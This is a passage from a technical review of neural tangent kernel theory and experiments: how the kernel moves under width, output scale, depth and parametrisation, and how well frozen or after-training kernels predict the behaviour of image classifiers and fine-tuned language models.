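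The kernel grows so little for the target 1 because two larger changes nearly cancel. Training lengthens u + v by about 5% and shortens u − v by about 5%. The kernel is proportional to ‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖², so the first-order changes cancel and only a second-order increase remains. For the target 10, u + v lengthens by 55%, which is too much for the cancellation to keep the kernel's growth small.

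At finite width, the kernel also differs from its infinite-width limit because the initial weights are random. The starting value of λ varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2/√n, which is 10% of its mean at n = 100. At that width, for a target of 1, the choice of seed affects the kernel about twenty times as much as training does.

The conservation law holds for any differentiable loss because the loss derivative cancels in the division. Under squared loss, f stops at the target, but under the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f)), f keeps growing as long as training continues, and the kernel grows with it. At n = 100, f reaches 1 after about 1.4 units of time, when the kernel has grown by 0.5%, and f reaches 10 after about 8,000 units, when the kernel has grown by 41%. Widening the network delays this growth but doesn't prevent it, which is why the fixed training time in the theorem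 matters.

With one input, only the size of the kernel can change. If every entry of a kernel grows by the same factor, training follows the same path faster and ends at the same predictions, because the factor cancels in k(x) · K⁻¹y. A change in the kernel's shape does alter the predictions, and it takes at least two inputs to see one. Let

f(x) = (x₁u + x₂w) · v/√n

and train on the input (1, 0) with target 10 and the input (0, 1) with target 0. Start with u, v and w at right angles, each with squared length n = 100. The kernel matrix is initially 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Training raises the first diagonal entry to 2.83 and the second only to 2.41, since the first input's weights u grow while w stays the same.

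The size of the change relative to the original matrix is 0.33, but the kernel distance, which ignores scale, is only 0.003. A study that reports just one of these numbers could describe the same kernel as strongly changed or nearly constant.

### The neural tangent hierarchy

The equation of motion gives the kernel's rate of change in terms of T, but T also depends on the parameters and changes during training. Its rate of change involves a fourth-order tensor, whose rate of change involves a fifth-order one, and so on. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, call this infinite chain the neural tangent hierarchy. Writing K⁽²⁾ for the eNTK and K⁽³⁾ for T, each equation has the same form:

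dK⁽ʳ⁾/dt = −Σ K⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾(…, z) σ(z)

No finite set of these equations determines the kernel for a general network, because the last equation always contains an unknown higher-order tensor. The two-layer linear network is an exception because f and λ determine the entire chain, with K⁽³⁾ = 4f/n, K⁽⁴⁾ = 4λ/n and K⁽⁵⁾ = 16f/n².

The hierarchy is useful because the higher tensors shrink with width. For deep fully connected networks with smooth activations and m neurons per layer, Huang and Yau prove that K⁽ʳ⁾ is at most of order 1/m^(r/2−1), up to powers of log m. This bounds the fourth-order tensor by order 1/m and the sixth by order 1/m². At initialisation the third-order tensor is also of order 1/m, because its leading part averages to zero. These bounds limit the kernel's rate of change to about (1 + t)/m at time t. Earlier proofs had given 1/√m, although experiments had suggested 1/m.

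Huang and Yau make the system solvable by cutting the chain at some order p and holding K⁽ᵖ⁾ at its initial value. The two-layer linear network with n = 100 and target 10 is well outside the kernel regime, and its kernel grows by 41%. Holding K⁽³⁾ at its initial value of zero predicts no growth. Adding one more equation and holding K⁽⁴⁾ at its initial value of 0.08 predicts 39% growth.

The guarantees for general networks require very large widths. Huang and Yau prove that training drives the loss to zero if the width is at least of order N³ for N examples, where earlier work required N⁴. For 1,000 examples, N³ is a billion neurons per layer, ignoring constants and the bound's dependence on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. At smaller widths, the truncated equations still approximate training, but for a shorter time and with larger errors.

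### Output scale

Multiplying a network's output by a constant α has much the same effect as changing its width. The network F = αf reaches the target y when f reaches y/α, so a large α lets the network fit the data with small changes in its weights. For the two-layer linear network, the kernel's growth factor becomes

√(1 + y²/(α²n))

| Width n | Output multiplier α | Target y | Kernel growth |
|---|---|---|---|
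| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 41% |

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a large multiplier puts almost any differentiable model into the kernel regime if its initial output is zero. The model need not be wide, or even a neural network. For squared loss they derive a test that uses only quantities at initialisation:

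κ = (size of the residual) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

When κ is far below 1, the loss falls a long way before the Jacobian changes much, and training is lazy. In the two-layer linear network with α = 1, κ is y/(2√n), which is 0.05 for a target of 1 and 0.5 for a target of 10. A small κ is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training, so a network with a large κ can still train lazily.

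Larger initial weights work like a larger multiplier. Doubling all the weights of the two-layer linear network multiplies its output by 4 and raises its initial kernel from 2 to 8. If the starting output is still zero, training to the target 10 at n = 100 then increases the kernel by 3% instead of 41%.

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, tested the combined effect of the width h and the multiplier α. They trained networks with three hidden layers of width h on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, split into two classes, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude. They subtracted each network's initial output so that it started from zero, and divided the loss by α² to keep training times comparable. When they plotted the kernel's relative change against α√h, the results for different widths fell on one curve. The change was about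 as large as the initial kernel when α√h was around 1.

The explanation compares how long a neuron's input takes to change substantially with how long lazy training takes to fit the data. The input changes at a rate of about 1/(α√h), so a substantial change takes a time of about α√h. The fitting time depends on neither α nor h. If α√h is large, training therefore ends before the neurons have changed much. If it is small, the neurons change substantially while the output is still far too small to fit the targets, and the weights have to keep growing.

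Geiger and colleagues found that when α√h is small, the relative change in the kernel grows as (α√h)^(−a), with a about 1.3. Their heuristic scaling argument, which assumes that all the layers grow by the same factor, predicts a = 2/(1 + 1/L) for L hidden layers. This gives 1.5 for three hidden layers and 1 for one, which agrees with the exact formula for the two-layer linear network.

In the lazy regime, Geiger and colleagues measured a change in the kernel proportional to 1/(α√h). At fixed α, this falls more slowly with width than the 1/m in Huang and Yau's bound. The two exponents are not directly comparable, because Huang and Yau's bound is on the rate of change and increases with training time, whereas Geiger and colleagues measured the total change at the end of training.

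The rule also fails for networks barely large enough to fit their training data. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) argues that the output of such a network must respond nonlinearly to changes in its weights, and that the network is therefore in the feature-learning regime whatever the multiplier.

Whether kernel movement improves accuracy depends on the architecture and the data. In 2019, Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, both in the usual way and with α = 10⁷, which makes training lazy. Test accuracy was 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training for a VGG-11, and 91.0% and 56.7% for a ResNet. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their training images, so part of the gap is a failure of optimisation. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to very small eigenvalues, which make some patterns extremely slow to learn. They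 note that a different convolutional network, designed to avoid this problem, had reached 77.4% in linearised form.

Geiger and colleagues found that lazy training performed better than feature learning in five of eight set-ups, all with fully connected networks. Feature learning was better for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They also cite a later experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, in which feature learning was better at every dataset size. Quadrupling the data halved the error with feature learning but cut it by only about 37% with lazy training.

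### Parametrisations in which the kernel always moves

Since α√n controls how much the kernel moves, a multiplier α that shrinks as 1/√n cancels the effect of width. The mean-field parametrisation does this by dividing the sum over hidden neurons by n instead of √n. In the two-layer linear network, this gives f = u · v/n and a growth factor of √(1 + y²). For a target of y = 1, the kernel grows by 41% at width 100, at width 10,000 and in the infinite limit. The smaller output also makes the kernel n times smaller, so the learning rate has to be n times larger for training to take the same time.

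An infinitely wide network in this parametrisation has no fixed kernel. Its state is a distribution over the incoming and outgoing weights of its neurons, and a differential equation describes how that distribution changes during training. Each neuron responds to the combined output of all the others, so random differences between individual neurons average out, but the features still change.

For a two-layer network that multiplies a sum over m neurons by α(m), Chizat and colleagues show that the expected κ is at most of order

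1/√m + 1/(m α(m))

With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as m grows and the network becomes lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays constant. In an experiment on data generated by a network with three hidden neurons and 100-dimensional inputs, adding neurons to the trained network raised the test error under the 1/√m scaling, while the error stayed near zero under 1/m. This task favours feature learning, since a network can solve it by turning a few neurons towards the three directions that determine the output.

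The maximal-update parametrisation, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, extends the idea to deep networks. It sets each layer's initial scale and learning rate so that the change in every hidden layer's activations does not shrink to zero as the width grows. For plain gradient descent, this means dividing the output of an NTK-parametrised network by a further √n and multiplying the learning rate by n. With one hidden layer, it reduces to the mean-field parametrisation.

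A wide network is therefore in the kernel regime only if its parametrisation makes α√n grow with width. The growth factor √(1 + y²/(α²n)) varies smoothly, so the two-layer linear network has no sharp boundary between the regimes. Huang and Deng (2026) also describe the transition as a crossover in their review of such limits, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, and note that whether a sharp transition exists depends on the model.

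### Depth relative to width

The infinite-width theorem keeps the depth constant while the width grows. In a deep network, small random differences in each layer can multiply. Consider a linear network whose layers have n neurons and independent normal weights, scaled so that each layer preserves the squared length of its input on average. The actual squared length changes by a random factor with variance 2/n. After L layers, the relative variance of the squared length is

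(1 + 2/n)^L − 1 ≈ e^(2L/n) − 1

This is about 0.22 both for 10 layers of width 100 and for 100 layers of width 1,000. The eNTK contains these squared lengths as factors, so its variation between seeds depends on the ratio of depth to width. Making a deep network wider reduces this variation only if the width grows proportionally faster than the depth.

The effect depends on the initial weights. Small weights put a network in the ordered regime, where different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, while large weights put it in the chaotic regime, where similar inputs drift apart. The boundary between the two is called the critical point, or edge of chaos. According to *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026), Hanin and Nica, and Seleznova and Kutyniok, established that the depth-to-width ratio governs departures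 from the infinite-width limit in fully connected networks at the critical point and in the chaotic regime. Suitably scaled residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, do not show this effect. In linear recurrent networks, the deviations build up faster and depend on the ratio of depth to the square root of width.

Matveev and colleagues looked for the same effect in convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers (L) and 16 to 256 channels per layer (C). They trained each network to tell aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 small CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and three random seeds. They measured variation at initialisation by the dispersion, which is the variance of K(x, x) over 1,000 random initialisations divided by the square of its mean. They measured movement by what they call rotation, which is the kernel distance, computed on 256 images, between the start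 and end of training.

At the critical point, the dispersion rose with the ratio of depth to number of channels (L/C), and the curves for different numbers of channels nearly coincided. In the chaotic regime, the dispersion also rose, but the curves stayed apart, so L/C alone did not determine the dispersion. In the ordered regime, it stayed small at every depth.

Unlike the dispersion at initialisation, the kernel's rotation during training generally increased with L/C in all three regimes, including the ordered one. With 256 channels in the ordered regime, rotation grew about tenfold with depth while the dispersion hardly changed. Kernels that agree closely across seeds at initialisation can therefore still change a lot during training. Deep networks in this regime also train poorly, and Matveev and colleagues suggest that the additional training steps may account for some of the rotation.

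Width kept the kernel's shape stable more reliably than its size. In the convolutional networks with the smallest L/C, the kernel rotated little, but its change relative to the initial kernel was of order one, so it mainly changed in scale. In comparable fully connected networks at the critical point and in the chaotic regime, the relative change also became small. At the same L/C, the convolutional kernels rotated more than the fully connected ones, particularly when L/C was small. Matveev and colleagues tested one family of tanh networks on one two-class task, and they caution that their finite sizes do not establish a limit in which depth and width grow together.

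The distribution of the initial weights also affects the build-up with depth. An orthogonal weight matrix preserves the length of every input exactly, so in the linear example the random factor at each layer is always 1 and the variance is zero. At infinite width, orthogonal and normal weights give the same NTK. Guillen and Gerken therefore calculated the corrections of order 1/width in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2026), including the first corrections to how the kernel changes during training. These corrections level off with depth for orthogonal weights and tanh activations, but not for normal weights. The calculation covers only fully connected networks.

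### Linearised attention

Transformers contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) study a simplified version of attention in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*. If X is the matrix of training inputs, one per row, their attention step replaces X with XXᵀX. They then train a two-layer ReLU network of width m on the result.

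The matrix G = XXᵀ holds the dot products between inputs, and the attention step replaces it with G³. If κ is the ratio of G's largest to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue, the ratio for G³ is κ³. Minoza and colleagues conclude that the width must be at least of order κ⁶ N log N, where N is the number of examples, for the kernel to come close to its infinite-width limit. For MNIST, κ is about 1,000, so with 60,000 images the formula gives a width of nearly 10²⁴. For CIFAR-10, the width exceeds 10²⁹. In their experiments with an ordinary ReLU network, the distance between the trained network's predictions and those of the infinite-width kernel fell as width increased. With the attention step, the distance rose and fell on MNIST and increased on CIFAR-10.

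These thresholds are weaker evidence than the title suggests. The attention step has no trainable parameters, so the model is a fixed transformation of the data followed by an ordinary two-layer network, which does have an infinite-width limit. The proof sketch relies on the matrix Bernstein inequality, which gives an upper bound on how much the kernel differs from that limit. An upper bound can show that a given width is enough, but not that a smaller width fails. Minoza and colleagues also rescale each transformed input to length 1 in practice, which changes the matrix G³ that the theorem uses.

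The theorem measures how far the finite-width kernel is from its limit, and the experiments compare predictions. Neither measures how much the eNTK changes during training. In the two-layer linear network at n = 100, the initial kernel typically differs from its limit by 10%, but training with a target of 1 then changes it by only 0.5%. A kernel can therefore be far from its limit and still stay nearly constant during training.

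## How far the kernel moves in practice, and what the moved kernel can predict

For the two-layer linear network, a formula gives the kernel's exact growth from the width, the output multiplier and the target. No such formula exists for a deep image classifier or a language model, so researchers compute the kernel at several checkpoints and compare the matrices. To test whether the movement matters, they freeze the kernel at one checkpoint, fit a model that uses only that kernel, and compare the model's predictions with the network's.

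### Kernel distance and kernel velocity

Take the kernel matrices K and K' of one network at two checkpoints, on the same inputs. Multiply them entry by entry and add up the products to get ⟨K, K'⟩, and write ‖K‖ for √⟨K, K⟩. The kernel distance, as Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define it, is

S(K, K') = 1 − ⟨K, K'⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K'‖)

The distance between two kernel matrices is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, with each matrix treated as a long list of numbers. It lies between 0 and 1 because kernel matrices are positive semidefinite, and it is 0 when one matrix is a multiple of the other.

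The kernel velocity at time t is the distance the kernel covers in a short interval, divided by the length of the interval:

v(t) = S(K at t, K at t + dt) / dt

Fort and colleagues use an interval of 0.4 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

Both measures ignore scale, as the linear network with two inputs showed, and neither indicates whether the change helps the network learn the task. Suppose two examples start with K(x, x) = 1 and a cross-entry of 0, and training moves the cross-entry to either 0.5 or −0.5. The kernel distance is 0.106 in both cases. If the two examples have the same label, a cross-entry of 0.5 raises the eigenvalue of the shared pattern from 1 to 1.5, so the network learns the label faster, while −0.5 lowers the eigenvalue to 0.5 and slows learning.

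The velocity also depends on the interval between measurements. Suppose the kernel turns steadily by 0.1 radians every 0.4 epochs. The distance over that interval is 1 − cos(0.1), or about 0.005, which gives a velocity of 0.0125 per epoch. Measuring every 0.2 epochs gives half that velocity, because for small angles the distance grows with the square of the angle. A kernel that turns by 0.1 radians and then turns back also has the same velocity as one that keeps turning. Random batches can cause this back-and-forth movement, so a steady velocity does not prove that the kernel is making steady progress. Comparing checkpoints many epochs apart shows whether the kernel kept turning or only moved back and forth.

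### The first epochs of a ResNet

In 2020, Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are datasets of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. They computed the kernel distance between many pairs of epochs and found that the kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs and much more slowly afterwards.

The usual training recipe for this network lowers the learning rate in steps, which alone could slow the kernel down. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 run with a constant learning rate. The kernel still moved fast at first, and its velocity then settled at a low value above zero.

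They compared this slowdown with a change in how much random batches influence the outcome of training. They trained a parent network up to some epoch, then trained two copies of it, the children, to the end with different random batches. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two children's weights. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two children. A barrier near zero means both children ended up in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss.

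Children that separated at the start of training ended in different basins, while the barrier between children that separated after two or three epochs was close to zero. The later the children separated, the closer their final kernels were. The parent's kernel velocity fell over the same epochs as the barrier, and Fort and colleagues describe the two as tightly correlated. However, many quantities fall early in training, so the correlation does not establish that settling into a basin slows the kernel, or the reverse.

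It is unclear exactly when the barrier ends. Fort and colleagues repeated the measurements on a six-layer convolutional network, a wider residual network and a ResNet20 without batch normalisation, and they put the end of the barrier at about epoch 1 in one passage of their appendix and about epoch 10 in another.

Later work disputed the idea that the kernel mostly stops changing after this phase. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it keeps changing through most of training. In Mohamadi and colleagues' regressions on all of CIFAR-10, accuracy kept changing until epoch 150 in some networks, which suggests the same. Both results are compatible with a low but nonzero velocity, since small changes can add up over a hundred epochs.

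### What the initial kernel costs

A network whose kernel never moved would behave like its linearisation at the start of training:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

The linearised network has the same parameters as the original, but its tangent features stay at their initial values, so its kernel is constant. If both networks train well, the gap in accuracy between them measures how much the kernel's movement helps.

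Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured this gap for two convolutional networks, LeNet (about 60,000 parameters) and AlexNet (about 60 million). They trained AlexNet on ten kinds of snake from ImageNet, chosen because they are hard to tell apart, with 13,000 training and 500 test images. All networks used squared loss and trained for 100 epochs. Each multiplier in the table is the factor by which they widened each layer.

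| Network | Data | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet ×60 | MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet ×60 | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet | Ten snake classes | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet ×4 | Ten snake classes | 57.0% | 39.2% |

On MNIST, the linearised LeNet at its normal width did about as well as logistic regression on the raw pixels. Widening the network closed most of the gap on MNIST but only about a third of it on CIFAR-10. For AlexNet, the gap went from 18.6 to 17.8 points. This change is too small to be meaningful, because each figure comes from a single run and, with 500 test images, the sampling error of one accuracy is about two points.

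Part of the gap comes from poor fitting. The linearised LeNet reached only 42.9% accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images. With ten outputs for each of 50,000 images, it has to match 500,000 numbers using 60,000 parameters, which a linear model cannot do for arbitrary targets. The ordinary LeNet has the same number of parameters and fitted 92% of the training images, so the parameter count alone does not explain the poor fit. Samarin and colleagues also found that the Jacobian's effective rank was far below its number of rows, even in wide networks. This supports Chizat and colleagues' explanation that very small eigenvalues limit lazy training.

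### Freezing the kernel after some training

Fort and colleagues asked how much ordinary training a network needs before its kernel is good enough to keep. They trained the full network up to epoch t, linearised it there instead of at the start, and trained the linearised model for another 200 epochs:

f_lin(x) = f_t(x) + ∇f_t(x) · (θ − θ_t)

Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at initialisation. Linearising later, from somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90 onwards, matched the accuracy of a network trained normally for all 200 epochs. So within the first 15% to 45% of training, the network acquires a kernel good enough to reach its final accuracy.

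The linearised models used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the network's own, which could explain some of the difference. To check this, Fort and colleagues also trained the unmodified network at 0.001 from the same checkpoints, for up to 1,000 epochs. It beat the linearised model only from checkpoints in the first few epochs, and its advantage disappeared when the error barrier did. Early in training, therefore, the kernel changes in useful ways even when the steps are small. After that, a frozen kernel describes training at the low rate well, but not training at the usual rate.

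Some of the later agreement is built into the method. Under squared loss, the earlier formula for training with a fixed kernel applies, with epoch t as the starting point:

f(x) = f_t(x) + k_t(x) · K_t⁻¹(y − f_t)

The first term is everything the network had already learned by epoch t. If the network fits its training data exactly at that point, y − f_t is zero and the linearised model is identical to the network. A later start therefore makes it easier for the linearised model to match the network, and the fast improvement over the first three or four epochs reflects a better starting function as well as a better kernel. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linearised training where its test error was lowest, which makes its results look somewhat better.

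The linearised model of a wider residual network improved in the same way, but this time, when Fort and colleagues put the resulting weights back into the original network, its accuracy did not improve. The weights had apparently moved beyond the region where the linear approximation holds.

### Predicting from a snapshot alone

A stricter version of the test drops the starting function:

1. Train the network to epoch t and compute the kernel on the training inputs.
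2. Fit a kernel model to the labels from scratch. With squared loss, its prediction is k_t(x) · K_t⁻¹y.
3. Compare that prediction with the network's on new inputs.

A small example shows why a moved kernel might predict better than the initial one. The linear network with inputs (x₁, x₂) from the previous section started with kernel entries of 2 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training on a target that depended only on x₁ raised them to 2.83 and 2.41. If we fit each kernel to one new example, the input (1, 1) with target 1, the initial kernel predicts 0.5 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the moved kernel predicts 0.54 and 0.46. The moved kernel attributes more of the new target to x₁, which helps if the new target also depends mainly on x₁.

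Several studies found that the kernel of a fully trained network does very well on this test. Engel and colleagues cite four of them, including Long's *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021), in which support vector machines using the kernel after training reached the network's own test accuracy. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) studied kernels from large pretrained networks and found that generalised cross-validation, a classical formula that needs only the training data, accurately predicts the test error of regression with such a kernel, though the network's own error can differ.

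The last layer helps explain why the kernel taken at the end of training gives high accuracy. In a classifier, this layer computes each score as W · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations in the final hidden layer. The derivative of that score with respect to W is φ(x), so the tangent feature includes φ(x) and the trained network is a linear function of its own tangent features. A kernel model can therefore represent the trained network, although fitting the labels need not lead to exactly that solution.

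Engel and colleagues point out another weakness of comparing models by accuracy: two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Their ResNet18 classifies 93.07% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If a kernel model had the same accuracy but misclassified an entirely different 6.93%, the two would disagree on about one image in seven.

Engel and colleagues therefore compared the models image by image. They fitted a linear classifier on top of the kernel, using the network's training data, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to the correct class. They compared these probabilities using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of test examples that both models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the trace kernel reached correlations between 0.70 and 0.88, so the two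 models ordered 85% to 94% of pairs the same way.

A smaller accuracy gap between the kernel model and the network does not always come with a higher correlation. For a fully connected network on two MNIST digits, the kernel model's accuracy was within 0.03 points of the network's, and the correlation was 0.71. For a convolutional network on two Fashion-MNIST classes, the kernel model was 2.2 points less accurate than the network, but the correlation was 0.88. Comparing the kernels gives a similar result. BERT-base, a pretrained language model, was fine-tuned here to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

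| Kernel | ResNet18: accuracy difference | ResNet18: correlation | BERT-base: accuracy difference | BERT-base: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace kernel, diagonal set to 1 | −0.3 | 0.78 | +0.1 | 0.81 |
| Trace kernel, original scale | −0.5 | 0.66 | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sum of logits, projected | −0.3 | 0.41 | +0.5 | 0.72 |
| Final hidden layer only | −0.2 | 0.63 | −0.1 | 0.52 |

All four kernels come within a percentage point of the network's accuracy, including the one that uses only the final hidden layer, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether the rest of the kernel contributes anything. The correlations differ more clearly between kernels, and the normalised trace kernel has the highest on both networks.

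The kernels differed more in a harder test. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to a single target class, so the network learned to predict that class whenever the square was present. On test images with the square, the trace kernel's accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the network's. The final-layer kernel, which had been 3.5 points off on clean images, fell 81 points behind. The gradients of the earlier layers clearly contained information that the last layer's did not. The trace kernel's correlation was lower than in the other experiments, at 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on images with the square.

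### Where snapshots fall short

Even a perfect match at the end of training would not mean that the final kernel explains how the network learned. Adding up the one-step identity over training under gradient flow gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − ∫ Σ K_t(x, x') ℓ'_t(x') dt

with the sum over the training inputs and the integral from time 0 to T. The exact account involves every kernel along the way, each weighted by the loss derivatives at that moment. Those derivatives tend to be largest early in training, when the kernel is also changing fastest, so much of the fitting happens under kernels that no longer exist at the end.

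Vyas and colleagues measured how test error falls as the training set grows, and found settings in which the error of real networks falls with a steeper power of the sample size than the error of their initial kernels. Using the kernel of a network already trained on a fixed number of examples did not eliminate the difference. Suppose a network's error falls as N^(−0.5) and a kernel's as N^(−0.3), where N is the number of training examples, and the two errors are equal at 1,000 examples. At 100,000 examples, the kernel's error is 2.5 times the network's. A trained network's kernel that matches the network at one dataset size may therefore fail at a larger one, unless the kernel is taken from a network trained on the larger set.

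In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) compared networks with their linearisations at initialisation. On some tasks the network did worse than its linearisation, and they traced the overfitting mostly to changes in the kernel during training. Which of the two did better, and by how much, depended on the architecture, the task and the amount of data. The linearised networks could still rank certain tasks by how hard they are for the full network, even where the accuracies were far apart.

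These findings are compatible because they concern different uses of the kernel. The initial kernel approximates a trained convolutional network poorly, but it can give some indication of which tasks are easy. The final kernel approximates the trained network's predictions well on similar data, in part because it contains the network's own last layer. Neither kernel describes how training proceeds between initialization and the end.

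### Does a transformer's kernel settle early?

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. For attention, *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that the kernel converges to a fixed kernel during training.

The theorem concerns the limit of infinite training time. It gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot be used to determine whether the kernel settles after one epoch or a thousand. It also does not imply that the final kernel resembles the initial one, because the kernel converges in any network whose weights converge, including one deep in the feature-learning regime. The only stated conditions are a convex loss and a training set. The theorem must need another condition, because the logistic loss is convex but makes the weights and kernel of the two-layer linear network grow for as long as training continues.

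Kernel distances between successive checkpoints would show when the kernel settles, but only if they are computed on a large enough sample. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, and the kernel starts with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Training then raises every entry between two different examples of the same class to 0.5. On ten points, one from each class, the kernel matrix has no such entries, so the kernel distance is 0 and the kernel looks settled. On 1,000 points, 100 from each class, the distance is 0.80.

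Zhang and colleagues also report that their training method cut the time to pretrain a vision model by about 21%. That result isn't evidence about the kernel, because the method picks the examples with the largest errors and never computes a kernel.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a specific task, usually for a few epochs and with a small learning rate. We can expect the kernel to move less here than in training from scratch. By the equation of motion, the kernel changes at a rate proportional to the residuals, which may already be small when fine-tuning starts.

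The size of the loss derivative at the start of fine-tuning depends on how the model is set up for the task. A new output layer with random weights at first gives each of two classes a probability of around 0.5. Alternatively, a prompt lets the model use its existing output layer, for example to classify a film review by choosing between "great" and "terrible" as the next word. If the prompted model already gives the right word a probability of 0.8, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss has size 0.2 instead of 0.5. All else equal, the kernel then starts to move at 40% of the speed it would with a new output layer.

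*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) developed a theory of this idea and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning with prompts often behaved as a fixed kernel predicts. The theory assumes that the new task is closely related to pretraining, meaning that the pretrained model's gradient on the new task goes to zero as the width grows.

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, drop that assumption. For a transformer of width d with a single output and squared loss, they prove that the kernel changes by at most order 1/√d over the whole of fine-tuning. The proof has three steps:

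1. Starting from random weights, pretraining moves the weights by a distance of at most order 1/√d.
2. Fine-tuning moves them by another distance of the same order, so they stay in a slightly larger ball around the random starting point.
3. Inside that ball, the tangent features change slowly as the weights move, so the kernel stays nearly constant.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. A d×d matrix whose entries have variance 1/d has a length of about √d, so a move of order 1/√d changes it by a fraction of order 1/d. For a width of 2,000, that is 0.05%, times a constant. Pretraining on hundreds of gigabytes of text is unlikely to leave the weights so close to where they started. The argument also has the awkward consequence that, if the pretrained weights lie inside the ball, the pretrained kernel is nearly the same as the random one. Pretraining can then help only by supplying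 better starting outputs, not better features. The theorem describes fine-tuning in a model that was in the kernel regime all along, and doesn't show that real pretrained models enter that regime.

The set-up also differs from ordinary practice in smaller ways. It divides the attention scores by the width of each head instead of the square root of that width, and its learning rate shrinks as 1/d.

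Sun and Raskutti test whether the kernel of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, predicts how many examples a task needs. They compute the kernel before any fine-tuning, on 100 examples from each dataset, and fit a power law to its eigenvalues, in which the k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−2β). According to the theory, the error after fine-tuning on N examples should fall as N^(−2β/(2β+1)), so a larger β means faster learning. Sun and Raskutti do not measure how much the kernel moves in a real model.

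Among three classification tasks, β was 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for detecting paraphrases and 0.51 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. As predicted, the model learned them in that order, from fastest to slowest. For three tasks of scoring how similar two sentences are, β was 0.60, 0.58 and 0.54, and the order again matched the prediction.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Two groups of three tasks would both be ordered correctly by chance once in 36 attempts, and the uncertainty on the 0.60 is larger than its distance from the 0.58. The predicted effect is also modest, since the formula gives errors at 1,000 examples that differ by a factor of about 1.4 between β = 0.62 and β = 0.51. In addition, the eigenvalues do not depend on the labels, so two tasks on the same sentences would have the same β even if one were trivial and the other impossible.

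Reinforcement learning is a case where a fixed kernel looks less plausible. In this stage of training, a language model generates responses, a reward scores them, and the update makes the well-scored responses more likely. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, describes each step with the kernel at that step, so the account stays valid if the kernel moves. It splits the kernel into two parts. With φ for the final hidden layer and W for the output layer,

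K = (φ · φ') I + W (∂φ)(∂φ')ᵀ Wᵀ

where I is the identity matrix over the vocabulary and ∂φ holds the derivatives of φ with respect to all the earlier parameters. The first part is the layerwise eNTK of the output layer and the second is the eNTK of everything below it.

The first part is similar for different contexts. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine between the final hidden layers of different samples averaged 0.61 and never fell below 0.25. In Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 0.66, with a minimum of 0.04. When φ · φ' is positive for two contexts, rewarding a token in one raises that token's score in the other, and by more than any other token's. Since the model generated the rewarded token itself, the update reinforces a preference it already had. Tomihari offers this as a reason models become more confident and less varied after reinforcement learning.

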